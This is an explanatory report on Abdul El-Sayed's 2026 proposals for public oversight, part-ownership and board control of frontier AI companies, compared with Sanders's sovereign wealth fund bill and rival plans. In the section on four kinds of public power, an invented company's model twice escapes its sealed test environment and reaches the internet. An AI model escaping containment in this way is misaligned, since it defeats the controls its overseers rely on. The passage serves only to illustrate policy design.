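# Abdul El-Sayed's call for public oversight of AI

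## Who Abdul El-Sayed is and what public oversight means

On 13 September 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, then the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Michigan, said in a television interview that the country needs public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI*, from CBS News, quotes him on its purpose, which is to keep the technology from serving "the interests of a few" at the expense of everyone else. He has since won the seat and takes office on 3 January 2027.

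### From public health to the Senate race

El-Sayed, 42, trained as a physician and an epidemiologist, someone who studies how and why disease spreads through populations. The son of Egyptian immigrants, he grew up around Detroit and studied at the University of Michigan. He earned a doctorate in public health at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, then finished a medical degree at Columbia University in 2014. He taught epidemiology at Columbia instead of doing a residency, the supervised hospital training that leads to a medical license, so he has never practiced as a licensed doctor.

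His government jobs were in local public health. In 2015, when he was 30, Detroit's mayor put him in charge of rebuilding the city's health department. A nonprofit had taken over the department's work when the city went bankrupt. In that job he led an effort to test schools for lead after the water crisis in nearby Flint, and opposed a refinery's plan to emit more sulfur dioxide. From 2023 to 2025 he ran the health department of Wayne County, which includes Detroit. He oversaw a network of air monitors there and started a program to buy and cancel residents' medical debt. The program had erased about $95 million by September 2026, though his campaign had at one point credited it with erasing $700 million, which was its goal.

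El-Sayed had run for office once before the Senate race, losing the 2018 Democratic primary for governor to Gretchen Whitmer by more than 20 points. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and a leader of the American left, endorsed him in the closing weeks of that campaign, citing his support for "Medicare for all", a single government insurer covering everyone (WKAR, *Bernie Sanders Endorses El-Sayed In Michigan Governor's Race*, 2018). El-Sayed campaigned for Sanders's 2020 presidential bid, and he had Sanders's endorsement again when he entered the Senate race in April 2025. Sanders told Weigel that El-Sayed would help create an economy that "works for all of us, not just the few" (*Bernie-backed El-Sayed runs for Senate in Michigan*, 2025).

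In July 2026, El-Sayed told volunteers in Grand Rapids that they were building "a movement of the many against the money" (Cappelletti, 2026, *How Abdul El-Sayed rose from political oblivion to progressive breakthrough in Michigan*). He ran on Medicare for All, an end to military aid to Israel, and campaign finance reform. He rejects the label of socialist and calls himself a capitalist. His September sentence about AI therefore extended his long-standing complaint about insurers and political donors to a new industry.

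The seat was open because Gary Peters, the Democratic incumbent, did not run again. The primary was on 4 August 2026 and the general election on 3 November. El-Sayed's main Democratic opponents were Haley Stevens, a member of the US House, and Mallory McMorrow, a state senator who ended her campaign on 5 July. Whitmer, Peters and the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer supported Stevens, and outside groups spent more than $60 million to help her. El-Sayed led Stevens by 14,893 votes out of more than 1.5 million when the Associated Press called the primary, Cappelletti reports. In November he defeated the Republican Mike Rogers, a former congressman who had narrowly lost the 2024 race for Michigan's other Senate seat.

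### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

El-Sayed aims his proposals mostly at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarize a contract and work through a chemistry problem, whereas older systems did a single job. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", and the set of frontier models changes quickly. In May 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven frontier models, with ChatGPT-5.5 as OpenAI's entry. By the end of September, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and was holding it back over safety concerns, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

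The Center for American Progress judges that three American developers have a clear lead. They are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also develop frontier models, as do Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

A law needs a more precise definition than "most capable". Legislators have usually set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher in their own AI safety laws. Both thresholds become outdated as more models pass them. Sexton cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed the European threshold by June 2025, and that by 2030,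 357 will have passed it and 239 will have passed the American one. Many of those models will be far from the frontier by then. Sexton proposes defining the frontier by what models can do and letting a federal body revise the definition.

El-Sayed's June 2026 plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), refers to "frontier AI labs" but gives no threshold for which companies count. The omission matters more for him than for most politicians because his plan would change who owns the companies and who sits on their boards, whereas a disclosure rule that covered too many companies would give them some extra paperwork.

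### Four powers that often go under one name

El-Sayed complains that AI is dangerous and that a few people control it and profit from it. He proposes several remedies. Two days before the interview, a summary accompanying Roth (2026), *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*, described his aim as utility-style regulation of AI firms, together with "partial public ownership" and "elected or appointed board members". These are three separate powers, and his June plan adds a fourth, inspection. The table gives one example of each from the plan.

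| Power | How the public uses it | Example from the June plan |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation by law | Congress writes rules that courts can enforce | AI may not fire weapons autonomously |
| Inspection by an agency | Officials examine a system and rule on it | An independent agency evaluates frontier models before release |
| Public ownership | The public holds shares and receives income from them | Americans own half the equity and receive a yearly dividend |
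| Public control | Directors whom the public elects or its officials appoint outvote the rest | Those directors hold half the board seats plus one |

An invented company, Marram AI, illustrates the differences. Private investors own all of Marram's shares and elect its ten directors. The company has just finished a new model. Twice during Marram's own tests, the model got out of its sealed computer environment and reached the internet, and the engineers do not know why. A competitor plans to launch a similar model within weeks, and Marram's managers want to launch first.

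Suppose the public has only a law that forbids any company to release a model that has escaped during testing until the developer has found and fixed the cause. The law covers the competitor as well as Marram, so Marram loses nothing by obeying it, and a company that breaks it faces fines or prosecution. Public shareholders and directors can't impose these penalties, and an agency can do so only where a statute allows it. But if Marram's managers keep quiet about the two escapes, prosecutors may hear of them only from a whistleblower, or after the model has done damage. Legislators also have to foresee the problem, and a model may fail in a way nobody thought to forbid.

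If the public had an inspecting agency, its engineers would read Marram's test logs, run their own tests and find the escapes even if the managers didn't mention them. They could hold this model back and let a safer one through, judging each case in a way that a general rule doesn't allow. They could not tell Marram what to build next or claim any of its profits. The agency would have only the powers that Congress gave it through legislation.

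Such an agency could do all, some or none of the testing itself. El-Sayed's plan asks for one like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because "we don't let pharmaceutical companies test their own drugs". But drug companies run or pay for most trials of their own products, and the FDA reviews the results and decides whether to approve them. An AI agency that worked this way would review Marram's test reports and might never run the model. This would cost less than independent testing but rely more on Marram's honesty. El-Sayed's later plan, *AI Under Control* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), proposes an agency that could enter the labs, block releases and order shutdowns.

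Public ownership would bring the public income, which a statute or an inspector does not. If a public fund held half of Marram's shares and Marram paid shareholders $4 billion in a good year, the fund would receive $2 billion, or roughly $6 for each of about 340 million Americans. But shareholders do not decide when a product ships. If the fund's shares carried votes, it could help choose directors and so gain some control over the company. Otherwise it would only collect its money. The public would also gain from a profitable launch, which would give it a reason to want the risky model released.

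With public control, six of Marram's ten directors answer to the public. Even if no law forbids the release and no inspector has objected, they can vote six to four to postpone the launch, replace the chief executive or move computing power from new products to finding out why the model escaped. This is the most direct way for the public to influence what Marram builds. It doesn't affect the competitor unless the public has a majority on that board too, and the public earns nothing from it while private investors hold the shares. The six directors would also see mostly what the managers chose to show them. Directors of an ordinary company are legally required to look after its shareholders, so El-Sayed would require every frontier company to become a public benefit corporation, whose charter obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

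Public oversight ordinarily means that a body answerable to the public has the power to inspect, set conditions on or stop what AI companies do. Laws enforced by an agency fit that definition, and a public majority on a company's board can exercise much of the same power from inside. Owning half the shares without votes would not be oversight. El-Sayed recognizes this gap in his June plan, where he endorses a bill by Sanders to move half the equity of the largest AI companies into public hands, then says he would go "one step further" because Americans deserve a seat at the table.

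The plan cites three precedents as proof that "we've done this before", but they support different powers. State utility commissions can veto major decisions by power companies but don't own or manage them, so their record is evidence about regulation and inspection. The Federal Reserve has public-interest directors, but the public holds no shares in it. Only the Norwegian energy company Equinor combines public ownership with a say in control, since the state is a shareholder and, by the plan's account, holds board seats. A reader could find the utility example convincing and still doubt that public directors would run an AI company well.

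### Federal law in September 2026

No binding federal statute on the safety of frontier AI existed when El-Sayed gave the interview. In June, the law firm Brooks Pierce found no comprehensive federal law on developing or deploying AI (*The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Steptoe, another law firm, listed one enacted law in a selective tracker updated on 3 August (*Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker*, 2026). That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, deals with sexually exploitative images published without the subject's consent. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call judged that no safety bill had enough support to move (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Federal testing of models,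 at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relied on companies' consent.

The executive branch had nonetheless shown that it could take a model off the market. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, calls the result a de facto licensing system and objects that the administration ran it without explicit authority from Congress and under a framework it refused to publish. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, the system falls short of public oversight, because voters and legislators cannot check how officials use their power when the standards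 are unpublished.

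## January to June 2026: from data centers to public ownership of AI

### Terms for data centers

El-Sayed's first proposals on AI were about data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. In January 2026 his campaign published *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), which lists eight conditions for them. By the campaign's count, developers had proposed at least 15 data centers in Michigan within a year.

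Under the conditions, a data center would have to pay for all the power it needs, without passing any cost on to other customers, and could not make the local grid less reliable. Utilities could not use the new demand to sidestep Michigan's clean energy laws, which let fossil fuel plants stay open if the state runs short of capacity. Developers would have to hire Michigan contractors with federally registered apprenticeship programs, and would face penalties if they did not create the local jobs they promised. Cooling systems would have to recirculate their water. Residents would get a say in approving each project and a binding agreement on local benefits, such as buried power lines or a better water treatment plant. The last condition requires every agreement to include penalties, though the list gives no amounts.

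The biggest fight was over a data center complex that Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital planned on 575 acres of farmland in Saline Township, in the same county as Ann Arbor. The township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land, then voted 4–1 to settle after the developer and the landowner sued, as The Gander (2025) reported. The site will draw about 1.4 gigawatts, which El-Sayed's campaign said was more than the city of Detroit uses, according to The Gander's *Abdul El-Sayed releases plan to rein in data center expansion in Michigan*.

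The state had already addressed part of his concern about electricity rates. In December 2025 its utility regulator approved the power contracts between the utility DTE Electric and an Oracle subsidiary, on terms set out in *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (Michigan Public Service Commission, 2025). The subsidiary must stay for at least 19 years and pay for at least 80% of the contracted power even if it uses less. If it leaves early, it owes up to ten years of minimum bills. DTE must absorb any cost of serving the site that it can't recover from the subsidiary, and in a power emergency it must cut off the data center before its other customers. DTE calculated that those customers would be about $300 million better off because the data center would help pay the grid's fixed costs.

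Within weeks, the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2026) objected that DTE had answered the order with a counterproposal that protected existing customers less, and asked the regulator to reopen the case. The regulator also has no authority over where a data center goes or how much water it uses, so it could not have imposed El-Sayed's terms on water and local consent. The water term would have changed little at Saline, where Governor Whitmer had said the complex would use closed-loop cooling anyway.

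US senators don't grant approval for data centers. El-Sayed told Planet Detroit (2026) that he meant the list as a guide for local officials and for federal legislation, because small townships can't keep pace with rich companies. He conceded that he was unlikely to get such a law passed before Trump left office. He did not support a moratorium on data centers, although Sanders and some Michigan environmental advocates did. He argued that towns were proposing moratoriums because they were waiting for a federal minimum standard, and that Congress should set it.

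### From the buildings to the companies

In May, Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* still described El-Sayed's AI agenda as built around data centers. At a debate on 28 May he went further, calling for AI companies to be treated as public utilities and saying they were too dangerous to operate without government control. By the time he spoke to the news site Bridge Michigan on 9 June, he had been telling audiences that "we're going to have to get to public ownership". He was the only candidate in the race to call for public ownership.

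He gave Bridge Michigan two reasons: no other industry could change the social contract so deeply or "cause human demise", and the country was "quickly running out of runway to regulate it". His campaign plan later that month added a third, that AI "was built on our data and our labor". The first two are reasons for strong regulation, with or without public ownership. The third is a claim to a share of the money, and it doesn't depend on AI being dangerous.

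El-Sayed saw that public ownership alone would not make AI safe. He asked Bridge Michigan to imagine that the public owns half the stock, nobody enforces the safety rules and "something catastrophic happens". He wanted both ownership and enforcement, and suggested federal bank supervision as a model.

The utility model is awkward for El-Sayed, who said in January that Michigan's utilities "bought off the politicians who are supposed to regulate them". A spokesman for his rival Mallory McMorrow replied that utility regulation in Michigan is "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". AI companies have far more money than DTE, so a regulator modeled on the state's utility commission would need better protection from political donors than El-Sayed thinks the commission has had.

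### How the Sanders bill would work

El-Sayed relied on Sanders's plan for public ownership, which Sanders had announced in the New York Times on 1 June. Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 18 June as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Under the bill, a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a government, would hold half the shares of every large AI company in the country.

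The bill extends well beyond the frontier companies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the European Union's AI Act. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. The article incorrectly says that money from all sources counts toward the $200 million, when only receipts from the AI businesses do.

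A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and the tax would apply only to the new AI company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) casts doubt on whether a large technology company can separate AI from the rest of its business, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. For example, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model could belong to either company.

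"A 50% tax on stock" can mean two things. Suppose Marram AI, the invented company from the previous section, has 100 shares. If it issued 50 new shares and gave them to the fund, the public would own 50 of 150, or a third. For the public to own half, Marram must issue 100 new shares, making 200 in all. The bill requires the second, since the Treasury must hold 50% of the shares "immediately after the tax has been paid", and all of its shares must be new. In general, a company with N shares must issue N × p/(1 − p) new ones to give the public a fraction p. The bill's penalty for underpayment replaces 50% with 60%, so Marram would have to issue 150 new shares instead of 100.

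Marram receives nothing for the new shares. An investor who held ten of the original 100 still has ten, but they now make up 5% of the company instead of 10%. If Marram is worth $1 billion before and after, that investor's stake falls from $100 million to $50 million.

The tax would keep costing companies that issue stock, although Sanders calls it "one-time". Whenever Marram sold a share to raise money, or gave one to an engineer as pay, it would also have to give the fund a free share, to keep the public's stake at half. This would make raising money more expensive, which matters in an industry that pays for computing power largely with investors' money.

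The fund would receive the same mix of share types that a company already has. If Marram's founder holds special shares with ten votes each, the fund would get the same number of them, so the founder couldn't use those shares to keep control. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each board as the shares allow. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

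Sanders describes the result as "equal representation" on each board. On Marram's board of ten, that would mean five public directors. They could block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger. But if managers could release a model without the board's approval, a motion to stop the release would fail five to five. Under El-Sayed's June plan, public directors would hold a majority and could pass the motion.

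### What the fund would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders bases its estimate of the fund's size on current valuations and promises every American more than $1,000 a year. If a half stake in the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth roughly $1 trillion that summer, so most of the fund's value would come from chipmakers, cloud computing companies and other large technology firms.

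The bill authorizes a yearly payout of 5% of the fund's average market value, minus running costs. The table divides that payout and some smaller ones among 340 million people.

| Assumption | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of $7 trillion, the bill's formula | $350 billion | about $1,030 |
| 4% of $7 trillion | $280 billion | about $820 |
| 1% of $7 trillion | $70 billion | about $205 |
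| 5% of $3.5 trillion, if valuations halve | $175 billion | about $515 |
| 5% of $1 trillion, if the fund holds only half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $50 billion | about $145 |

The lower percentages matter because it is unclear where the cash for payouts would come from. Sanders told reporters that it would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies that pay a 1% dividend would give the fund only 1%, whatever percentage the formula authorizes. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but each sale would reduce its votes. Under the bill, no payout may *require* the fund to sell shares, which is narrower than the ban on sales that Roll Call and Axios both report.

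Nobody would receive a check automatically, either. Congress would have to appropriate the money each year, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. The checks would reach the full $1,030 only if Congress spent all of the money on them.

Sanders also told the Associated Press that the fund would lose nothing even if the AI bubble burst (Newsday, 2026). The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but the public would own half of whatever value disappeared, and people who had come to rely on the payments would see them shrink. Alaska's oil fund, which Sanders offers as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

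### Whether it is a tax

The most serious legal objection is that the bill would take private property without the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy before Sanders released the bill's text, argues that seizing half of a company is as plainly a taking as seizing half of a house, even if the government calls it a tax. It cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. It adds that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, whereas an ordinary tax takes only money. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares, and the plan would make no financial sense.

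Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose article inspired the bill, reply that Congress may collect taxes in things other than cash. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild the oyster beds of Chesapeake Bay. The professors argue that shares are just as ordinary an article of commerce.

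The oyster case supports the form of payment in Sanders's bill but not the amount or the control, because Maryland received only shells, while the bill would take half of a company and a vote on how to run it. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. Excises, which are taxes on activities, are exempt. The bill labels its tax an excise on "AI activity", but the amount owed depends on how many shares a company has, not on how much AI business it does, so a court could well decide that it is a direct tax on property. No court has ruled on a federal tax like it, and the bill looks more likely to lose than to win.

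### For and against public ownership

Sanders's moral argument is that AI companies owe the public a share because they trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. The Volokh Conspiracy answers that nearly everything people make, including houses and refrigerators, draws on inherited knowledge, and that writers whose work a company copied illegally can sue for damages. This is a good answer to the claim that the public already owns half of AI, but it doesn't address a more practical argument from Bearer-Friend and Polcz. They write that investors value AI companies so highly partly because they expect AI to move income from workers to shareholders. If that happens, a public that owns shares will get richer just as its wages fall, and if it doesn't, the shares will be worth less but fewer people will need the money.

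Some people would gain more than others. The new shares would dilute retirement accounts and public pension funds, a possibility Axios asks about. Someone with $20,000 of retirement savings in the covered companies would immediately lose $10,000, nearly ten years' worth of $1,030 checks, while someone with no savings would lose nothing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are therefore probably right that the plan redistributes wealth downward overall, though many middle-class savers would pay part of the cost.

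Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the tax could push AI work abroad and would lower the valuations on which Sanders bases the $7 trillion. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters overseas if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, unless it did substantial business in its new country. It can do little about founders who start new AI companies abroad.

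David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objected on political grounds, warning that a government that owned AI would use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and enforce approved opinions. In a remark aimed at AI executives, he wrote on 5 June that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". As Ma (2026) recounts in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Sacks blamed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment that they were now retracting.

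Half the votes would not give the government that much power, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. But the bill's protection against one-party control is weaker than its sponsor suggests. Sanders's office says the president would choose commissioners from a "list of bipartisan names". Under the bill, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up all the lists. They need only consult the other party's senior committee members about five of the seven seats, and one party may hold four seats. In 2026 Republican leaders would have written every list and Trump would have made every appointment. The Volokh Conspiracy advises progressives not to create powers they wouldn't want their opponents to have, which seems sound advice here.

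Some people who share Sanders's aims also think that ownership would backfire. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan E. Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government that owned half of Nvidia would want it to sell more chips, and would regulate it accordingly. They say that Norway's dependence on oil companies has similarly held back its climate policy. To prevent this, the bill would require the public's directors to put safety ahead of profit, but that requirement would not cover members of Congress, who would spend the income, or voters who expected a check. Schneier and his co-author would tax AI companies in cash and separately fund a public AI model, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. They acknowledge that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models.

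American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that public ownership of every competitor would lead rival companies to act alike, because each board would have directors with the same instructions. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. The ban could also hinder safety efforts. If all the companies were racing to release a risky kind of model, the commission might break the law by getting them to slow down together.

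### Trump's interest in public stakes

Public ownership also had support in the White House. On the day Sacks posted his warning, Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public, which would become "a partner", an idea Altman had first pitched to him in early 2025. Vice President JD Vance then indicated that the White House would support government stakes in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Within the administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children (Munis, 2026).

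The administration's version would be voluntary and probably much smaller. Sanders dismissed it as an offer to "buy off the public" with 5% of profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect private deals to produce shares without votes, which a later administration could give back. They also suspect that companies would get lighter regulation in return. Such shares could pay the dividend El-Sayed wants, but they would not give the public any oversight.

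### What McMorrow and Stevens proposed

Neither of El-Sayed's main rivals wanted the public to own AI companies. Haley Stevens stressed competition with China. She preferred partnerships between government and business, according to the Washington Examiner's *Michigan Senate candidate agrees with Sanders on public ownership of AI firms* (2026). She said AI companies should have "real skin in the game in supporting our tax base". In the House she had backed funding for the federal center that tests AI models.

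On data centers, Stevens proposed a bill to discourage frequent electricity rate increases (Planet Detroit, 2026). A utility that raised rates again within a year would lose federal funding. In the second and third years after an increase, it could raise rates only if it cut executives' pay by twice the percentage of the new increase. Michigan already makes utilities wait 12 months between requests for increases, so only the second- and third-year limits would add much there.

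McMorrow's plan was closer to El-Sayed's, and in May she used the phrase he would use on television in September. In *The Senate Is Sleepwalking into AI Disaster*, McMorrow promises to put AI "under public oversight, in the public interest, on the public's terms". Independent reviewers would have to approve frontier models before release. A national AI laboratory, modeled on the nuclear weapons laboratories, would give the government its own experts. Companies would report dangerous failures the way airlines report near-misses, and employees who exposed problems would have legal protection. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, called the plan "ambitious" and said it would make AI development safer, according to MIRS's *McMorrow Wants Law That AI System Can't Kill Someone* (2026).

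She proposed sharing the gains from AI through a "token tax" on its commercial use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The tax would pay for apprenticeships and for programs such as Medicaid and unemployment insurance. It would raise money from the first year, even from companies that make no profit, and would avoid the constitutional problems of taking shares. But businesses that use AI would bear much of the cost, whereas Sanders's tax would fall on the owners of AI companies.

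El-Sayed told McMorrow at the May debate that her proposals were "not enough" and attacked her 2024 vote for data center tax breaks. At that point, however, her plan for safety testing was more detailed than his. They differed mainly over who should run AI companies. McMorrow would have let private owners keep their shares and boards, and relied on outside reviewers to stop a dangerous release.

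## June 2026: the plan for public control of AI companies

Within three weeks, El-Sayed went from calling for public ownership to calling for public control. On 9 June he told Bridge Michigan that public shares needed to come with strong enforcement, through either utility-style regulation or shared governance of company boards. On a podcast three days later, he asked for "some system of public control". A hostile article by Le Mahieu in the conservative Daily Wire, *The Bernie Sanders Proposal Not Extreme Enough For Abdul El-Sayed*, quotes him asking what democracy is for if it doesn't protect people from existential risk. On 29 June his campaign released "AI Under Democracy", a plan that would give the public a majority on the board of every frontier company. In *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*, he told The New Republic that ownership "needs to go a step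 further, because we also need some control".

### The 22 proposals

The campaign's press release, Abdul for Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform*, lists 22 proposals, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Governance (5) | Public benefit charters; a "first, do no harm" standard; public majorities on boards; divestment by big technology companies; a ban on later industry jobs for public directors |
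| Ownership and workers (6) | Sanders's fund; a yearly dividend; an automation levy; free education; better unemployment benefits and wage insurance; loans for small businesses |
| Safety (11) | Interpretability standards; adversarial testing; a testing agency; biosecurity rules; a ban on political repression with AI; limits on AI that builds AI; incident reports; election rules; controls on chips; banned uses; a treaty |

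Most of the proposals are only a sentence or two long, so Congress would have to settle many details. The campaign edited the plan's web page on 20 September, but the quotations here come from the 30 June version.

### Charters and the duty to do no harm

Every frontier company would have to be a public benefit corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic already are, so the requirement would change little for them, and El-Sayed clearly doesn't think that status has been enough. Their directors must balance public purpose and profit, but that duty doesn't specify how much weight to give safety. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

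El-Sayed would therefore write a stricter rule into each charter: "First, do no harm". Abdul for U.S. Senate explains that profit "cannot come at the cost of public safety, civil rights, or democratic integrity". This rule conflicts with the directors' duty to balance. Suppose Marram AI, the invented company from earlier sections, has a model that catches dangerous prescription errors in hospitals but also writes convincing fraud emails. Directors who balance could release it with some safeguards, but the stricter rule, taken literally, would stop them from releasing it or any other general-purpose model, since people can misuse all of them.

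Doctors don't take the maxim literally either. Chemotherapy harms nearly everyone who receives it, but doctors prescribe it when they expect it to do more good than harm. A workable charter would have to name the harms that rule out a release regardless of its benefits. El-Sayed names one candidate elsewhere in the plan: meaningful help with making biological weapons.

### Five seats or six

On a board of ten, Sanders's five public directors could block a decision, since a tied motion fails, but could not pass one on their own. El-Sayed would reserve half the seats plus one, or six of the ten, for directors whom shareholders do not choose. Those six could, for instance, order an outside audit of the company's security even if the other four objected.

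If a law required a board vote before every release of a frontier model, five public seats out of ten would be nearly enough to prevent a dangerous release, because a tie would block it. Private investors would keep an equal say in the rest of the business. El-Sayed does not discuss this option. His six-to-four majority would not be very secure either, since one public director who sided with the managers would produce a tie.

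El-Sayed also endorses Sanders's bill but doesn't explain how its directors would combine with the six in his own plan. If the fund's directors did not count toward his six, shareholders would fill the other four seats, and the fund, with half the votes, could probably elect two of them. The public would then have eight of the ten seats, while private investors would still own half the company.

### Who would choose the directors

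Under the plan, public directors would be "publicly appointed or democratically elected", but the press release mentions only elections. Whether directors are appointed or elected would shape the boards at least as much as the number of seats.

If the president made the appointments, Trump could have filled six seats at each of the leading AI companies in 2026. Elections would avoid that but would attract the companies' money. In a House primary in New York that June, a political action committee funded partly by OpenAI's co-founders spent more than $7 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, although The New Republic reports that a committee backed by Anthropic spent $10 million to help him. An election that decided who ran OpenAI would matter far more to both companies, and few voters would know the candidates. El-Sayed doesn't specify who could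 vote or run for a seat.

Sanders's bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, answers more of these questions.

| | Sanders's bill | El-Sayed's June plan |
|---|---|---|
| Public seats on a board of ten | About five, through the fund's shares | Six, reserved by law |
| Who chooses the directors | A commission of seven, whom the president appoints from congressional leaders' lists | Officials or voters, not specified |
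| What the directors must pursue | Public goals such as safety and worker welfare, even against profit | The charter's balance of public interest and profit, and "do no harm" |
| Protection from shareholder lawsuits | Yes, when they pursue those goals | Not specified |
| Later jobs | Commissioners may not work for a covered AI company for five years | Public directors may not return to a major technology company |

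The directors' duties need to be defined before anyone takes a seat. An elected director might feel bound to serve the voters, but company law requires directors to serve the company. If Marram's six public directors delayed a launch and investors lost $1 billion, Sanders's bill would stop the investors from suing merely because the directors put public safety first. The bill expressly overrides the duty of directors in a public benefit corporation to balance interests. El-Sayed would keep that duty, so investors could argue in court that the directors had balanced those interests badly.

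In October, Austin (2026) observed in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that few people had described what democratic governance of AI would look like, and argued that it must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. El-Sayed's directors might well be representative, but he proposes no rule for publishing their votes and no way to remove a bad director. Sanders's bill would require the fund's shareholder votes to be published every quarter, but it is weaker on what happens inside the boardroom. It requires a yearly report on the actions of commissioners who sit on company boards, but elsewhere forbids them to sit on those boards.

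Others would give the decision to different people. In *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, the socialist magazine Jacobin (2026) warns that elites can keep control of a publicly owned industry. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people, to set the pace of frontier AI. Her assembly would be independent of both national governments and the companies, which would avoid the problem of presidential appointments. It would still need some government to enforce its decisions.

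### Breaking up with Big Tech

El-Sayed would make frontier AI companies independent of the big technology platforms. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to "divest controlling interests" within a transition period of unspecified length. He argues that these companies have invested in AI to control the next platform before it threatens their current ones. His examples are Google's stake in Anthropic, Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and Amazon's investments in both.

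The rule might not cover those examples. A minority stake usually doesn't give control, so Google could perhaps keep its Anthropic shares unless Congress defined "controlling" broadly. The rule would affect Google DeepMind most, because Google owns it outright. The only board above DeepMind now is that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Google would have to turn DeepMind into a separate company before a public majority could sit on its board. The new company would lose the search profits that help pay for its research. El-Sayed's list also leaves out Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which develop frontier models and also run other businesses.

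Sanders's bill would separate AI companies from other businesses more strictly than El-Sayed's plan. It would bar AI companies from sharing directors or entering joint ventures with companies outside the AI business. It would also make the platforms separate their AI data centers from their other businesses, and would give the public half the shares in the companies that ran them. El-Sayed's divestment rule covers only stakes in frontier companies, so the platforms would keep their data centers. Microsoft, for example, would still have influence over a company that needed its computers to train models, even if Microsoft owned no shares in that company.

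The ban on later jobs is meant to stop directors from going easy on a company in the hope of being hired. El-Sayed sets no end date, so the ban could last for life, and it would deter some of the engineers who understand frontier models best from serving as directors. It may also have a gap, because it covers "any major tech company" and a director of Anthropic might argue that Anthropic isn't one.

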